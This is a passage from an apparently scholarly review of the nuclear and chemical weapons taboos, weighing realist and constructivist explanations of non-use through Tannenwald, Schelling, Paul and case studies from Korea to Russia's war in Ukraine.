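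Tannenwald predicts what officials should say in private if each side is right. If material factors explain everything, they should talk about escalation, targets, the supply of bombs and other national interests. If a taboo is at work, some should mention it as an obstacle or call using nuclear weapons simply wrong, and whoever proposes using them should have to do most of the justifying. Records that contained only the first kind of talk would be evidence against her view. Realists may dismiss moral language as empty talk, but some officials who complained about the taboo in private wanted to get rid of it and had little reason to invent it, so their complaints are good evidence of a regulative effect, though not of a constitutive one.

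This test has a gap. Tannenwald allows that a very strong taboo might become an unspoken assumption that officials no longer mention, so both talk and silence could support her. Silence should count in her favour only when officials used to discuss the option freely, or when somebody raises it and the others respond as Cohen's audience did. From the Kennedy years onwards, the United States looked for non-nuclear alternatives in its defence plans, but both theories would predict this, so it should count for neither side.

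Price and Tannenwald's argument about deterrence would be wrong if leaders turned out to fear equal damage equally, regardless of how they classified the weapon that caused it.

### What makes the norms?

Even if norms shape interests, a realist will suspect that the norms themselves come from interests. Price and Tannenwald answer with the history of the ban on gas, in which people often pursued their interests but seldom got the outcome they wanted.

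In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had developed one. The delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban mattered little. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the champions of gas warfare, especially in the United States and Britain, wildly exaggerated what new gases could do, because they wanted tariffs on foreign chemicals and money for chemical warfare departments. Their claims frightened the public and revived the campaign for a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban on using it first. The other delegates accepted this partly because they thought it only repeated earlier bans. The Washington treaty never came into force, because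 France objected to its rules on submarines, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

American officials knew during these years that their country would lose a material advantage under a ban, and the United States led the effort anyway. That is hard to reconcile with Mearsheimer's view that the strongest states shape the rules to suit themselves. The nuclear norm raises a similar difficulty. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald attributes its growth partly to a worldwide grassroots movement against nuclear weapons and partly to Cold War politics. In her earlier article, she notes that it developed despite long-standing official American resistance and that it most benefits small states without nuclear weapons. A realist might reply that by 1991 the United States had the strongest conventional forces in the world and stood to gain if other countries did not use their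 nuclear weapons. That could explain why the United States came to favor the norm, but not how the norm arose despite American resistance.

Constructivists think people have always inherited both interests and norms, and that what they do with them changes both. This view avoids an endless regress over which came first, but it makes new norms very hard to predict. Price and Tannenwald concede that they did not study taboos that would have been useful but never appeared. They suggest machine guns in the First World War as an example, since both sides would have gained from a mutual ban. This is a problem for the theory that norms arise wherever they serve everyone's interests, and also for constructivists, who cannot explain why gas acquired a stigma and the machine gun did not except by recounting the history of each. Kowert and Legro find the same weakness elsewhere in Katzenstein's collection.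 Some contributors argue that great shocks such as a world war dislodge old norms, but nobody says how large a shock has to be, and some shocks strengthen existing beliefs.

### Why constructivists will not divide up the credit

Price and Tannenwald argue that fear, cost and uselessness may owe some of their force as causes of restraint to the norm itself. Crediting the norm only with the restraint these causes leave unexplained could therefore understate its effect. Armies in the Second World War were badly prepared for gas warfare, which looks like a practical reason for not starting it, but they were unprepared partly because legal and moral opposition had stopped gas from becoming a standard weapon. Similarly, a government may leave a weapon in storage because it has an alternative, but it would not have looked for an alternative to something it regarded as just another artillery shell.

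In the realist case's invented example, the actor faced an expected punishment of 20 and a loss of reputation of 30. The analyst would attribute both to self-interest and credit the norm only with *M*, the actor's own aversion. But if outsiders punish and shun violators only because they hold the norm, all 50 would disappear without it.

Wendt goes further and tells constructivists to stop trying to show that norms explain something extra, because this treats power and interest as a baseline with no social content. This is a convincing objection to assigning norms and interests percentages of an outcome, but explanations still need to be compared, and constructivists do compare them. Price and Tannenwald claim that states would have used nuclear and chemical weapons more often without the taboos, which is a claim about how much difference the norms made. Tannenwald has doubts about treating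 norms and interests as separate causes, but she still tests a material explanation against a normative one in her case studies.

Such a test favours realists, because it attributes every joint effect of interests and norms to interests alone. Any restraint it leaves unexplained is therefore strong evidence for a norm. But even if interests explain all the restraint, a norm may have shaped those interests years earlier by making a weapon look useless or a threat look unbearable. To find out, a historian would have to trace how people came to see the weapon or the threat that way.

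## A middle position: traditions kept for self-interested reasons

Some scholars agree with constructivists that a shared expectation restrains states from using nuclear weapons, but agree with realists that states keep to it because they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. A group of fishermen may leave a spawning ground alone for much the same reason, although nobody patrols it and none of them thinks it wrong to fish there. Each expects that if he casts a net, the others will start fishing there too, and everyone will catch less next year.

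### Schelling and the value of a clear line

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asks how enemies can keep a war limited when they cannot openly negotiate the limits. Each side needs a stopping place that it can expect the other to recognise. A border will do, even if the land looks the same on both sides.

Schelling suggests an experiment in which several people separately write out a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They may restrict the size of the bombs, the targets or anything else, but they win a prize only if they all write the same thing. Schelling predicts that only simple, obvious limits will attract many matching answers. Using no bombs at all is an obvious limit, but a limit of ten kilotons (an explosion equal to ten thousand tons of TNT) is no more obvious than nine or eleven, because bombs come in a continuous range of sizes.

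This is a reason to worry about even a very small nuclear explosion, because once a state has crossed the only obvious line, neither side knows where the next one is. Schelling also thought that the inhibition might disappear with the first use, so a government could not use nuclear weapons in one war and count on mutual restraint in the next. He wrote that a government wanting to be free to use the weapons should weaken the distinction in advance, for example by using nuclear explosives widely in earth-moving projects.

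By the time of his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) firmly supported keeping the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. He called non-use "an asset to be treasured". He was particularly struck by President Johnson's statement in September 1964 that no nation had used the atom against another for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling took this to mean that the nuclear powers had built up an investment over those years, which a first user would throw away.

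People who think this way will oppose nuclear explosions that seem harmless or even useful. In the 1960s and 1970s, critics of the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mainly by radiation, argued that it would tempt armies to use nuclear weapons. Similarly, critics of proposals to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosives objected that this would get the world used to nuclear explosions.

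Schelling's best evidence that governments paid to protect the asset is Soviet military spending in the 1960s. Throughout the decade, the Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear. Yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could carry conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear. Schelling calls this unacknowledged arms control. But the two superpowers could destroy each other, so ordinary deterrence also explains why both wanted the option of fighting without nuclear weapons.

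### Reputation and self-deterrence

*The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Paul, 2009) gives the most detailed account of why a state would hold back against an enemy that cannot retaliate in kind. T. V. Paul, a political scientist, argues that because the physical effects of nuclear weapons are so terrible, using them would make a state look bad, signal bad intentions and set a bad precedent. Governments foresee these consequences and hold back. Over time, each decision not to use the weapons becomes a reason for the next, and leaders come to want to continue the practice.

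Paul mostly uses "reputation" to mean esteem. Writers on deterrence more often mean being known for carrying out threats, and a nuclear strike might strengthen that kind of reputation. Paul argues that a good name was useful to both superpowers, which wanted to deter each other and to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. He calls non-use a partly "invented tradition" that helped make the great powers' nuclear monopoly look legitimate. His account also includes ideas about how a responsible state behaves, but he treats them as secondary to reputation.

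Paul did not always distinguish a taboo from a tradition so firmly, and in 1995 he used both words for the same restraint. *Taboo or tradition?* (2010), his response to Tannenwald's book, argues that a real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states have strategies that call for nuclear use in some circumstances and have considered it in many crises. This is a good argument against taking "taboo" literally, but a weaker one against Tannenwald, who warns that the word overstates the early norm. Also, a plan to answer a nuclear attack does not show that officials would consider a first strike on a country without nuclear weapons.

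The political scientist Scott Sagan defends a similar position in a 2004 chapter, *Realist Perspectives on Ethical Norms and Weapons of Mass Destruction*. He regards non-use as a pragmatic tradition, in which states habitually treat nuclear weapons as different and expect serious consequences if anyone stops doing so.

Paul calls this self-deterrence, meaning that such a state holds back because of what its own act would set off, even if the enemy has made no threat it needs to fear. The historian John Lewis Gaddis used the term in the title of an essay on American non-use between 1945 and 1958, *The Origins of Self-Deterrence*. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, also cites Gaddis for the view that a nuclear state can achieve very little by firing its weapons. Alone, that view is an argument about usefulness. It supports the existence of a tradition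 only if governments held back when they thought the gain from using the weapons was large.

### What the precedent is worth

The breach condition from the realist case needs one more term to cover precedent. Let *L* be the loss a state suffers because others follow its example. The state breaks the norm when

*G* > *pS* + *R* + *L* + *M*,

and *L* can be written as

*L* = *q* × *V* × *n*.

Here *q* is how much the breach raises the chance that others will stop holding back, *V* is what their restraint is worth each year to the state that commits the breach, and *n* is the number of future years that state's government cares about.

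Suppose a nuclear power is fighting a country that has no nuclear weapons and no protector, and a strike would bring a gain of 100. To isolate the effect of the precedent, assume that nobody would punish the attacker or think worse of it, and that its leaders have no scruples. If *q* is 0.5, *V* is 10 and the government looks 30 years ahead, the loss *L* is 0.5 × 10 × 30 = 150. This exceeds the gain, so the government holds back. The loss doesn't depend on the victim's ability to retaliate. It comes later, when other states feel freer to use nuclear weapons in their own wars. Paul adds that countries without nuclear weapons would want them if they saw one work.

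The same government would attack if it looked only five years ahead, because *L* would then be 25. It would also attack if it gained nothing from other states' restraint, because *V* would then be zero. A country with strong conventional forces has a lot to lose if weaker opponents feel free to use nuclear weapons, while one that relies on a few bombs to make up for a weak army may lose much less.

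Another weakness is that a self-interested government deciding whether to break a tradition counts only its own loss. If ten countries would each lose 150, the total harm is 1,500, but a government among them will still break the tradition for a gain of 160. Self-interest therefore gives a tradition less protection than its value to the world justifies.

### Institutionalism

This reasoning belongs to a broader school called institutionalism, which holds that states cooperate because shared rules serve their interests. Keohane and Martin (1995) set it out in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, a reply to Mearsheimer. They accept that states are self-interested and that no higher authority enforces agreements between them, and they expect cooperation only where states have significant interests in common. But they argue that even self-interested states often need rules to get what they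 want, because rules provide information about what others are doing, make promises more believable and single out one solution when several would work.

Keohane and Martin ask why governments put money and prestige into institutions if institutions do nothing. In 1990 Mearsheimer predicted that NATO would probably break up without the Soviet threat and that the European Community would grow weaker. Five years later the Community had become the European Union and admitted three new members, and NATO was studying whether to expand. Realists could reply that five years was not long, or that the strongest members still found these bodies useful, though the second reply comes close to conceding that institutions do something.

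One of Keohane and Martin's examples is a study by Ronald Mitchell, which found that new rules on the kinds of tanks ships may use sharply reduced deliberate oil discharges at sea, and that other plausible causes could not account for the change. Such an effect does not depend on shipowners coming to care about the sea. Keohane and Martin claim that institutions matter "independently" only in the ordinary social science sense that, if power and interests stay the same, it makes a difference whether the institution exists. They admit this is hard to test, because institutions rarely change while everything else stays constant.

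The tradition of nuclear non-use has no inspectors and no treaty that explicitly bans use by the nuclear powers. It doesn't need inspectors because a nuclear explosion is very hard to hide. It mainly gives states an obvious stopping place, in Schelling's sense. A practice that states could break unnoticed would need much more institutional support, since other states can't follow a precedent or punish a breach they never hear about.

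### Cost, credibility and rival norms

IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* presents work by Colleen Larkin and a co-author, who think the usual contrast between calculation and morality is too simple. They argue that scholars fail to distinguish two ways fear can restrain a state. The damage from retaliation may be so great that even a small chance of it deters the state, or the enemy's threat may be so credible that the state expects retaliation. Eisenhower threatened massive retaliation, which would have done enormous damage, but critics doubted the threat because carrying it out might have been suicidal.

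Small, accurate nuclear weapons show why the difference matters. The American B61-12 bomb has yield settings from 0.3 to 50 kilotons and may land within five metres of its target. A Minuteman III missile's warhead yields 300 kilotons and is much less accurate. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos with Minutemen would kill three to four million people, and that one with precise weapons might kill as few as 700. Such weapons make nuclear use more likely if the scale of the destruction is what restrains states, but less likely if credible threats restrain them, because an enemy will more readily believe that a government would use these weapons.

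Larkin and her co-author also argue that norms compete. Someone who cares about sparing civilians might prefer a precise nuclear strike to conventional bombing that would kill more people, and so disagree with someone who rejects all nuclear weapons. Campaigners often condemn nuclear weapons as indiscriminate, but defenders of precise nuclear weapons can agree that indiscriminate weapons are wrong and reply that theirs are not indiscriminate. The outcome depends on which side persuades more people.

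This is a serious problem for a tradition whose value lies in its clear line. If people came to care mainly about how precise a weapon was, they would replace a yes-or-no question with a matter of degree, which in Schelling's view makes a poor limit. This could happen without any government repudiating the tradition.

### Objections from realists and constructivists

Realists can say that this explanation appeals only to interests. It works even if *M*, the leaders' own aversion, is zero, so it does not refute the strong realist claim as the formula expresses it. But suppose every government forgot the tradition overnight while all the arsenals and alliances stayed the same. A state that had been holding back to protect the precedent would no longer have that reason and might attack, so it would be odd to say that the norm had added nothing.

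A more damaging realist objection is that precedents may not matter much. An American strike on a remote bunker might not make Pakistan more willing to use its own bomb twenty years later. Schelling asks what would have followed if Truman had used nuclear weapons against the Chinese in Korea, and answers that we do not know. The weapons might have come to look effective and ordinary, or a repeat of the horror of Hiroshima might have strengthened the restraint. In the second case, *q* would be negative, and the self-interested reason for preserving the record would disappear. The tradition can still restrain leaders who believe that breaking it would set a dangerous precedent, even if they are wrong, but then a historian has to show that they believed this. Surveys such as *Atomic Aversion* have looked for the same belief among the public.

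The constructivist argument that a state can lose its good reputation only where others hold a norm applies here too, and Paul's own account supports it. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, he credits scientists, peace movements and leaders of developing countries with making nuclear use more damaging to a state's reputation, partly through arguments about what is appropriate. Precedent also depends on shared ideas. A tiny nuclear explosion sets a precedent for larger ones only if people already put them in the same category, and calculations of self-interest don't explain why they do.

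Besides calculation, Schelling's lecture describes a "curse" on nuclear weapons and a feeling, somewhat beyond the reach of analysis, that they are simply different. He also notes that the calculating argument and the intuitive one lead to the same conclusion. As long as both support restraint, it is hard to tell which one motivates a particular leader.

### When such a tradition should fail

A tradition that states keep for self-interested reasons should fail when a government no longer expects to benefit from other states' restraint. The clearest case is a state losing a war for its survival, which has little reason to care about the next thirty years. Paul expects the greatest danger when a nuclear state has lost a large part of its territory, or when its leaders think a strike could end a war before their forces are destroyed. He also worries about states and armed groups that have never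 absorbed the tradition, and about smaller and more accurate weapons. In 2010 he warned that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had widened the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons to include pre-emption and action against terrorist groups.

The effect of a breach should also depend on why states were holding back. People still commit incest, and the taboo survives because everyone else condemns them. A tradition that is valuable because it has never been broken is more fragile. If the first state to use a nuclear weapon won its war and suffered little for it, the tradition would be worth much less to other governments, and a purely self-interested government would have no reason to keep holding back alone.

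## Did nuclear restraint hold where no one could retaliate?

Paul counts ten significant wars between 1945 and 1995 in which nuclear-armed states fought opponents without nuclear weapons. The non-nuclear side started or widened half of them. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of them.

Fear of retaliation in kind cannot directly explain this restraint, because the opponents had no nuclear weapons, although some had a nuclear-armed ally.

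### Tannenwald's comparison

Tannenwald compared what officials told each other in four American wars: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf in 1991. She chose wars in which American leaders did not have to fear nuclear retaliation, reasoning that a taboo is not needed to explain restraint if fear of mutual destruction already explains it. The United States used nuclear weapons in the first war but not in the other three, and the four span almost half a century, long enough for a norm to develop. She picked the United States because it had considered or threatened nuclear use more often than any other nuclear power and had always resisted a legal ban on first use.

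She uses declassified minutes and memos, memoirs, and some interviews, partly to see who had to justify their position.

In 1945, most officials who knew about the bomb assumed that the United States would use it on Japan as soon as it was ready. American aircraft had already burned down much of urban Japan. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive. Price and Tannenwald write that General George Marshall briefly looked into using atomic bombs on the battlefield to support an invasion.

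Japan is the baseline because it shows how Americans treated the weapon before it carried a stigma. The baseline is imperfect because the stakes changed along with the norm. In 1945 the United States was finishing a world war, and it never again fought for as much. Tannenwald also concedes that an open democracy with a humanitarian self-image may be an easy case for finding that norms matter.

### Korea: few bombs, then many

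North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. In late November Chinese troops entered the war in force, and the American-led army faced possible defeat. Truman's advisers discussed atomic weapons on and off for a year. Field commanders and Pentagon weapons specialists expected the bombs to break up enemy troop concentrations, and in a wider war they would have used them on air bases in Manchuria.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military advisers, had practical objections to using the bomb in Korea. The stockpile was small and might be needed in Europe. They saw few good targets, and they feared a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. The State Department worried about foreign opinion. One of its officials warned that the bomb had become "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", and that using it would seriously harm the United States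 even if its military effect were the same as that of ordinary bombs. When Truman let slip at a press conference that the weapon was under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington.

The air force chief of staff dropped the largest conventional bomb in the arsenal on a dam on the Yalu River, at the Chinese border, and it left only a small scar. He reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam, and Truman refused to use one. Truman later recalled that he could not order the slaughter of 25 million people or start a third world war. Both constructivists and realists can cite this recollection, because it includes a moral objection and a fear of escalation.

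Tannenwald doubts that targets were simply lacking, because officers who wanted to use the bomb were more likely to find them than officers who opposed it. In March 1951 a Johns Hopkins University research group reported many large targets but found the army unprepared to attack them, which she attributes partly to Truman's reluctance to plan for nuclear war. Her suspicion is reasonable, but an exercise that autumn confirmed how hard it was to locate large bodies of troops in time to bomb them. Realists can explain Truman's restraint quite well by the small stockpile, the elusive targets and the need to protect Europe. He also did not rule the weapon out altogether, and in April 1951 his administration authorised an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

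The stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, Eisenhower's first year in office, and the army now had smaller weapons meant for the battlefield. The National Security Council discussed nuclear use seven times in the spring of 1953. Eisenhower thought atomic weapons would be cheaper than conventional ones and suggested the area around Kaesong as a target. The Joint Chiefs still doubted that the weapons would help much inside Korea, but thought they would be highly advantageous outside it. The minutes show that Eisenhower and Dulles worried much more about allies and public opinion than about Soviet retaliation.

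This is good evidence that a norm discouraged nuclear use, but poor evidence that the norm was strong enough to prevent it. In late May the council approved a plan for a major attack on China, with atomic weapons, if the peace talks collapsed. Mustard gas would first drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, and the bombs would then kill them. The plan was to take effect the following year, but within weeks China accepted the terms offered. Tannenwald grants that Chinese restraint explains part of the outcome, and argues that the taboo gained time by preventing casual use of the bomb.

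Concern for protecting a valuable precedent can also hardly explain the restraint that began it. In the Korean records, Tannenwald found little sign that officials worried about showing the world that nuclear weapons were usable. General K. D. Nichols, one of the Pentagon's leading nuclear specialists, wanted to use them partly to show that America was willing to.

### Vietnam: a lost war and unused weapons

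The United States had plenty of warheads by the 1960s but did not use them in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later judged that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields there, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the actual war caused. He also recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply played very little part in the decision not to use them.

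Realists can explain American restraint in Vietnam better by fear of a wider war than by fear of retaliation in kind. Washington feared that a nuclear strike on North Vietnam, or an invasion, would bring in China, which had intervened in Korea. A war with China might require nuclear weapons, and in the worst case the Soviet Union would then join. The Joint Chiefs thought the danger smaller than the civilians did. They advised in 1964 that nuclear attacks would have a far better chance than conventional ones of stopping a Chinese offensive. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, found such advice appalling. In a memo to Johnson in February 1965, Undersecretary of State George Ball gave both a realist and a normative reason against using nuclear weapons on the Chinese. It would create nearly irresistible pressure for Soviet involvement, and people would say that America used the bomb only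 on non-whites.

Realists explain less well why officials were unwilling even to consider the nuclear option. In September 1967 a White House aide listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last, which the aide labelled "virtually unthinkable", was to lay waste to the southern part of North Vietnam with small nuclear weapons. Early in 1968, with American marines under siege at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington soon shut it down for fear of a leak. A study alone would not have brought China into the war, and because Khe Sanh was in South Vietnam, even a strike there would have been less provocative than one on the North. Still, Johnson had repeatedly sought assurances that conventional forces could hold the base, which reduced the temptation to use nuclear weapons.

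McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, both wrote later that they had found nuclear weapons abhorrent. Former officials have reason to remember themselves as scrupulous, but the record of a November 1964 meeting also shows McNamara saying he could not imagine a case in which nuclear weapons would be considered.

Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 Henry Kissinger and a few aides planned Duck Hook, an operation that combined heavy bombing, the mining of harbours and a ground invasion of North Vietnam, possibly with nuclear strikes on mountain passes. A more secret study considered nuclear strikes on the rail links to China. Nixon cancelled Duck Hook after mass protests that October. Tannenwald concludes that he did not share the taboo but that other people's belief in it constrained him. She thinks he would probably have used nuclear weapons if he could have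 done so secretly.

The protests, however, were against the war and its escalation, and Duck Hook would have been a huge escalation even without nuclear weapons. Nixon also wrote that he considered using nuclear weapons or bombing North Vietnam's dikes, and rejected both because of the uproar that would follow. So the episode shows that public opinion restrained a president who wanted a knockout blow, but not that the nuclear part of the plan was decisive.

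Vietnam is the hardest American case for realists. The war was long and costly, the United States lost it, and some senior officers believed that nuclear weapons would have helped. Westmoreland thought a few small ones might have ended the war quickly. He may have been wrong, since an enemy that survived years of heavy bombing might also have survived nuclear strikes on its bridges. That doubt and the risk of war with China give realists a defensible explanation of why no president used the weapons, but they do not explain why officials recoiled from discussing them.

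### The Gulf War: enough conventional force

In 1991, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but no nuclear weapons. Its massed troops and buried bunkers in the desert were potential targets, with few civilians nearby. American and allied ships in the region carried almost a thousand nuclear weapons. Some planners studied nuclear responses to an Iraqi chemical or biological attack, but the idea never reached serious political discussion. When Dick Cheney, the secretary of defence, asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said that Americans just don't do things like that.

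Realists can reply that the coalition did not need nuclear weapons. Tannenwald accepts this, but answers that the stigma against them helps explain why the United States had built such good alternatives. That may be true of the previous forty years, but 1991 is still a weak test of restraint because the coalition gave up very little by not using them.

In December 1990 President Bush privately decided that the United States would not use nuclear weapons against Iraq, even in response to a chemical attack. Officials had feared heavy casualties, particularly from such an attack, so his decision covered a worse war than the one that followed. In public the administration continued to threaten nuclear retaliation, a policy Secretary of State James Baker called "calculated ambiguity". This suggests that the leaders still valued the weapons for frightening Iraq, although they did not intend to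 use them.

### The Falklands and Afghanistan

Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982. British ships reportedly took nuclear depth charges to the South Atlantic, perhaps only because there was no time to unload them. According to Paul, the Argentine junta considered the possibility of a nuclear attack and dismissed it, because it thought that Britain would not risk the world's anger by breaking the taboo and that the superpowers would step in. But the junta also expected Britain not to fight at all, so its judgement of British intentions was unreliable. A realist can explain Britain's restraint without a norm, since the islands had little economic or strategic value, Britain itself was never in danger, and it won with conventional forces.

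The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989 and left without victory. Price and Tannenwald find it hard to explain why Moscow accepted a humiliating defeat without using nuclear weapons unless a norm inhibited it. Other reasons are possible. Guerrillas scattered through mountains make poor nuclear targets, and the Soviet Union bordered Afghanistan, so it would have had to worry about fallout. Paul suggests that Moscow may also have feared upsetting its nuclear balance with Washington and losing support among smaller states. Without Soviet minutes like the American ones from 1953, we can only guess whether the norm or these other considerations explain Moscow's restraint.

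### Has anyone had enough to lose?

One can object that the nuclear power in each of these wars could accept defeat. The United States risked losing South Vietnam, the Soviet Union Kabul, and Britain the Falklands, but none of them risked losing its own capital. No state that was free from fear of retaliation has yet had to choose between using nuclear weapons and losing something vital. Paul, who believes in the restraint, acknowledges that an issue of such importance has not yet arisen.

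Price and Tannenwald concede that this may be true but think it misses the point. In the 1950s, American leaders considered using nuclear weapons in conflicts that did not come close to threatening the nation's survival. Today most people assume that only the direst emergency could justify using them, if anything could. Price and Tannenwald take this change as a reminder that not everyone saw the weapons as revolutionary at first.

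Their answer is evidence against the claim that norms do nothing. A realist might attribute some of the change to the growth of the Soviet arsenal, but that arsenal mattered less in wars against countries Moscow would not have defended with nuclear weapons. The answer does not refute the more modest claim that norms give way when the stakes are high enough, because a desperate government could still use nuclear weapons even if the threshold for using them had risen a lot.

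The people who felt the inhibition most strongly tended to make an exception for desperate defence. Rusk said he would have taken no part in ordering a nuclear first strike, except possibly against a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded in Korea, called nuclear use the ultimate in immorality unless it was retaliation or the homeland's survival was at stake. In 1996 the World Court found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful but could not decide about extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is in question. So a state that used the bomb to save itself would be breaking only a stricter norm than the one many of these people held.

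Israel in 1973 is sometimes offered as a counterexample, since it had perhaps 20 to 25 nuclear weapons when Egypt and Syria attacked. But Paul found that Egypt had planned the war to avoid giving Israel a reason to use them. Egyptian troops were to cross the Suez Canal and stop a short way into Sinai, which Israel had occupied since 1967. President Sadat and his advisers were relying on Israeli restraint, but only up to a point. They believed that Israel would not use nuclear weapons to defend Sinai but might do so if its heartland were in grave danger.

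### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and no ally bound to defend it with them. When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, President Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences unlike any in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's strategic nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig 2026) reports that the UN General Assembly then voted to deplore the order. It also reports that Russian officials denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and pointed to their doctrine, which allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the state's existence.

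The most dangerous period came that autumn, when Russia's army was retreating and Moscow announced that it was annexing the Ukrainian regions it held and would protect them with all available means. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, publicly warned that nuclear use would have catastrophic consequences for Russia. The leaders of China, India and Germany spoke out against any use of nuclear weapons. In early November Russia officially stated that its doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation", and later that month G20 leaders meeting in Bali declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons inadmissible.

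Podvig concludes that the episode showed that nuclear weapons are essentially unusable. He stresses that governments on reasonable terms with Moscow objected, as well as Western ones. Russia also had to argue that its situation met the conditions for nuclear use, so the burden of proof was on Russia, as Tannenwald would expect under a taboo. Even Sergey Karaganov, a Russian analyst who wants Russia to use nuclear weapons against a NATO country, accepted in 2024 that Moscow would first have to explain itself to the non-Western world.

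A realist would start with Sullivan's warning, because a threat of catastrophic consequences is deterrence whether or not the reply would have been nuclear. China and India were also important customers for Russian oil, which gave Russia a reason to listen to them whatever it thought of their principles. Russia's threats may have been useful without a nuclear strike if they helped to keep NATO troops out of Ukraine, though Podvig does not think nuclear weapons proved an effective means of coercion. In November 2024 Russia loosened the wording that had embarrassed it. Its revised policy allows nuclear use when a conventional attack critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

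The threats have continued. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian officials believe Putin could launch nuclear strike on Ukraine, media reports*, a summary of a Bloomberg article from August 2026, reports a growing belief among Russian officials that Putin might at some point consider using a battlefield nuclear weapon as a last resort, although there were no signs of preparation. In the same article, Alexander Gabuev of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center called the risk extremely low because such weapons achieve little against dispersed troops, breaking the taboo would do Russia great political damage, and Russia could still escalate by conventional means. The first and last of these reasons are realist ones, and the two schools would disagree about how to interpret the second.

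Around the start of October, Russia threatened to use all its weapons, including nuclear ones, if anyone attacked Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic (Utusan Malaysia, *Russia ugut guna nuklear jika Barat terlibat konflik Ukraine*, 2026). This was ordinary deterrence, since NATO also has nuclear weapons. In November, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, gave a warning that did concern Ukraine. He claimed that NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike (Sanders, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, 2026). The week before, Putin had joined Presidents Trump and Xi in declaring that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one.

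The war in Ukraine has not tested restraint when a vital interest is at stake either, because, as Podvig observes, Russia could always avoid defeat by stopping the war and withdrawing its troops. Putin may see the stakes differently. Bloomberg reported that for him the only thing worse than continuing the war would be losing it. Outsiders do not know whether he seriously considered a nuclear strike in the autumn of 2022 or, if he did, whether his advisers talked about American missiles, Chinese disapproval, the state of the battlefield or a nuclear strike as something they simply would not do.

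## Were chemical weapons given up because they were useless?

Many soldiers and historians think poison gas is useless in general, though few people think that of nuclear weapons. If gas is useless, a norm had little to restrain. In *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection* (1990), the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson notes that machine guns, tanks, aircraft and submarines became standard weapons after the First World War, whereas armies used gas in only a few of the roughly 200 wars that followed.

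### Masks, movement and explosives

The military historian Bret Devereaux argues in a blog essay, *Collections: Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, that chemical weapons were given up because they were useless. In his account, modern firepower can destroy any fixed position, so the strongest armies survive by staying hidden and win by moving faster than the enemy can respond. Gas makes this way of fighting harder. Mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs, can leave the ground dangerous for days, and an army that has used it to break the enemy's line must then cross that ground. Sarin, a nerve agent, disperses quickly but is expensive to make and hard to store.

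Protection against gas is also cheap. Devereaux puts the price of a modern gas mask with filters at about $270 and a protective suit at about $200, compared with around $700 for the soldier's rifle. Nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. He concludes that a ton of high explosive does more damage than a ton of gas against a well-equipped enemy.

Meselson, whom Devereaux cites, shows that the effectiveness of gas depends heavily on the enemy's equipment. He estimates that in a light wind about one ton of sarin, some 300 heavy artillery shells' worth, would cause heavy casualties among unprotected people across an open square kilometre. Against unprotected soldiers, gas can match or beat the same weight of explosives, and it can do much better if the soldiers are in foxholes. Against soldiers with masks and suits, explosives do better. The protective gear also slows soldiers down,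 but mainly in hot weather, when a full suit has about the same effect as a rise of ten degrees Fahrenheit.

The First World War suggests that gas had modest military value. It caused about 3 per cent of the 15 million casualties on the Western Front. Comparing German ammunition records with British casualties, Meselson finds that gas shells were about as effective as explosive shells at causing casualties, so Devereaux overstates the case when he says that explosives were clearly better. But the casualties gas caused did not win battles. The official British history concluded that gas "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose". Germany was the only side with mustard gas from the summer of 1917 until the last weeks of the war, and this had no evident effect on the fighting.

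Historians usually cite fear of retaliation as part of the reason gas was not used in the European fighting of the Second World War. Meselson thinks this explanation is inadequate because military staffs seldom recommended gas. In 1944 Churchill asked his planners whether gas would help against the sites from which Germany was launching flying bombs at England, and they answered that it was unlikely to work better than high explosives. Devereaux adds that Stalin, with German troops close to Moscow, would hardly have given up a war-winning weapon out of conscience or fear of escalation. Churchill's question also poses a problem for constructivists, since he evidently regarded gas as an option.

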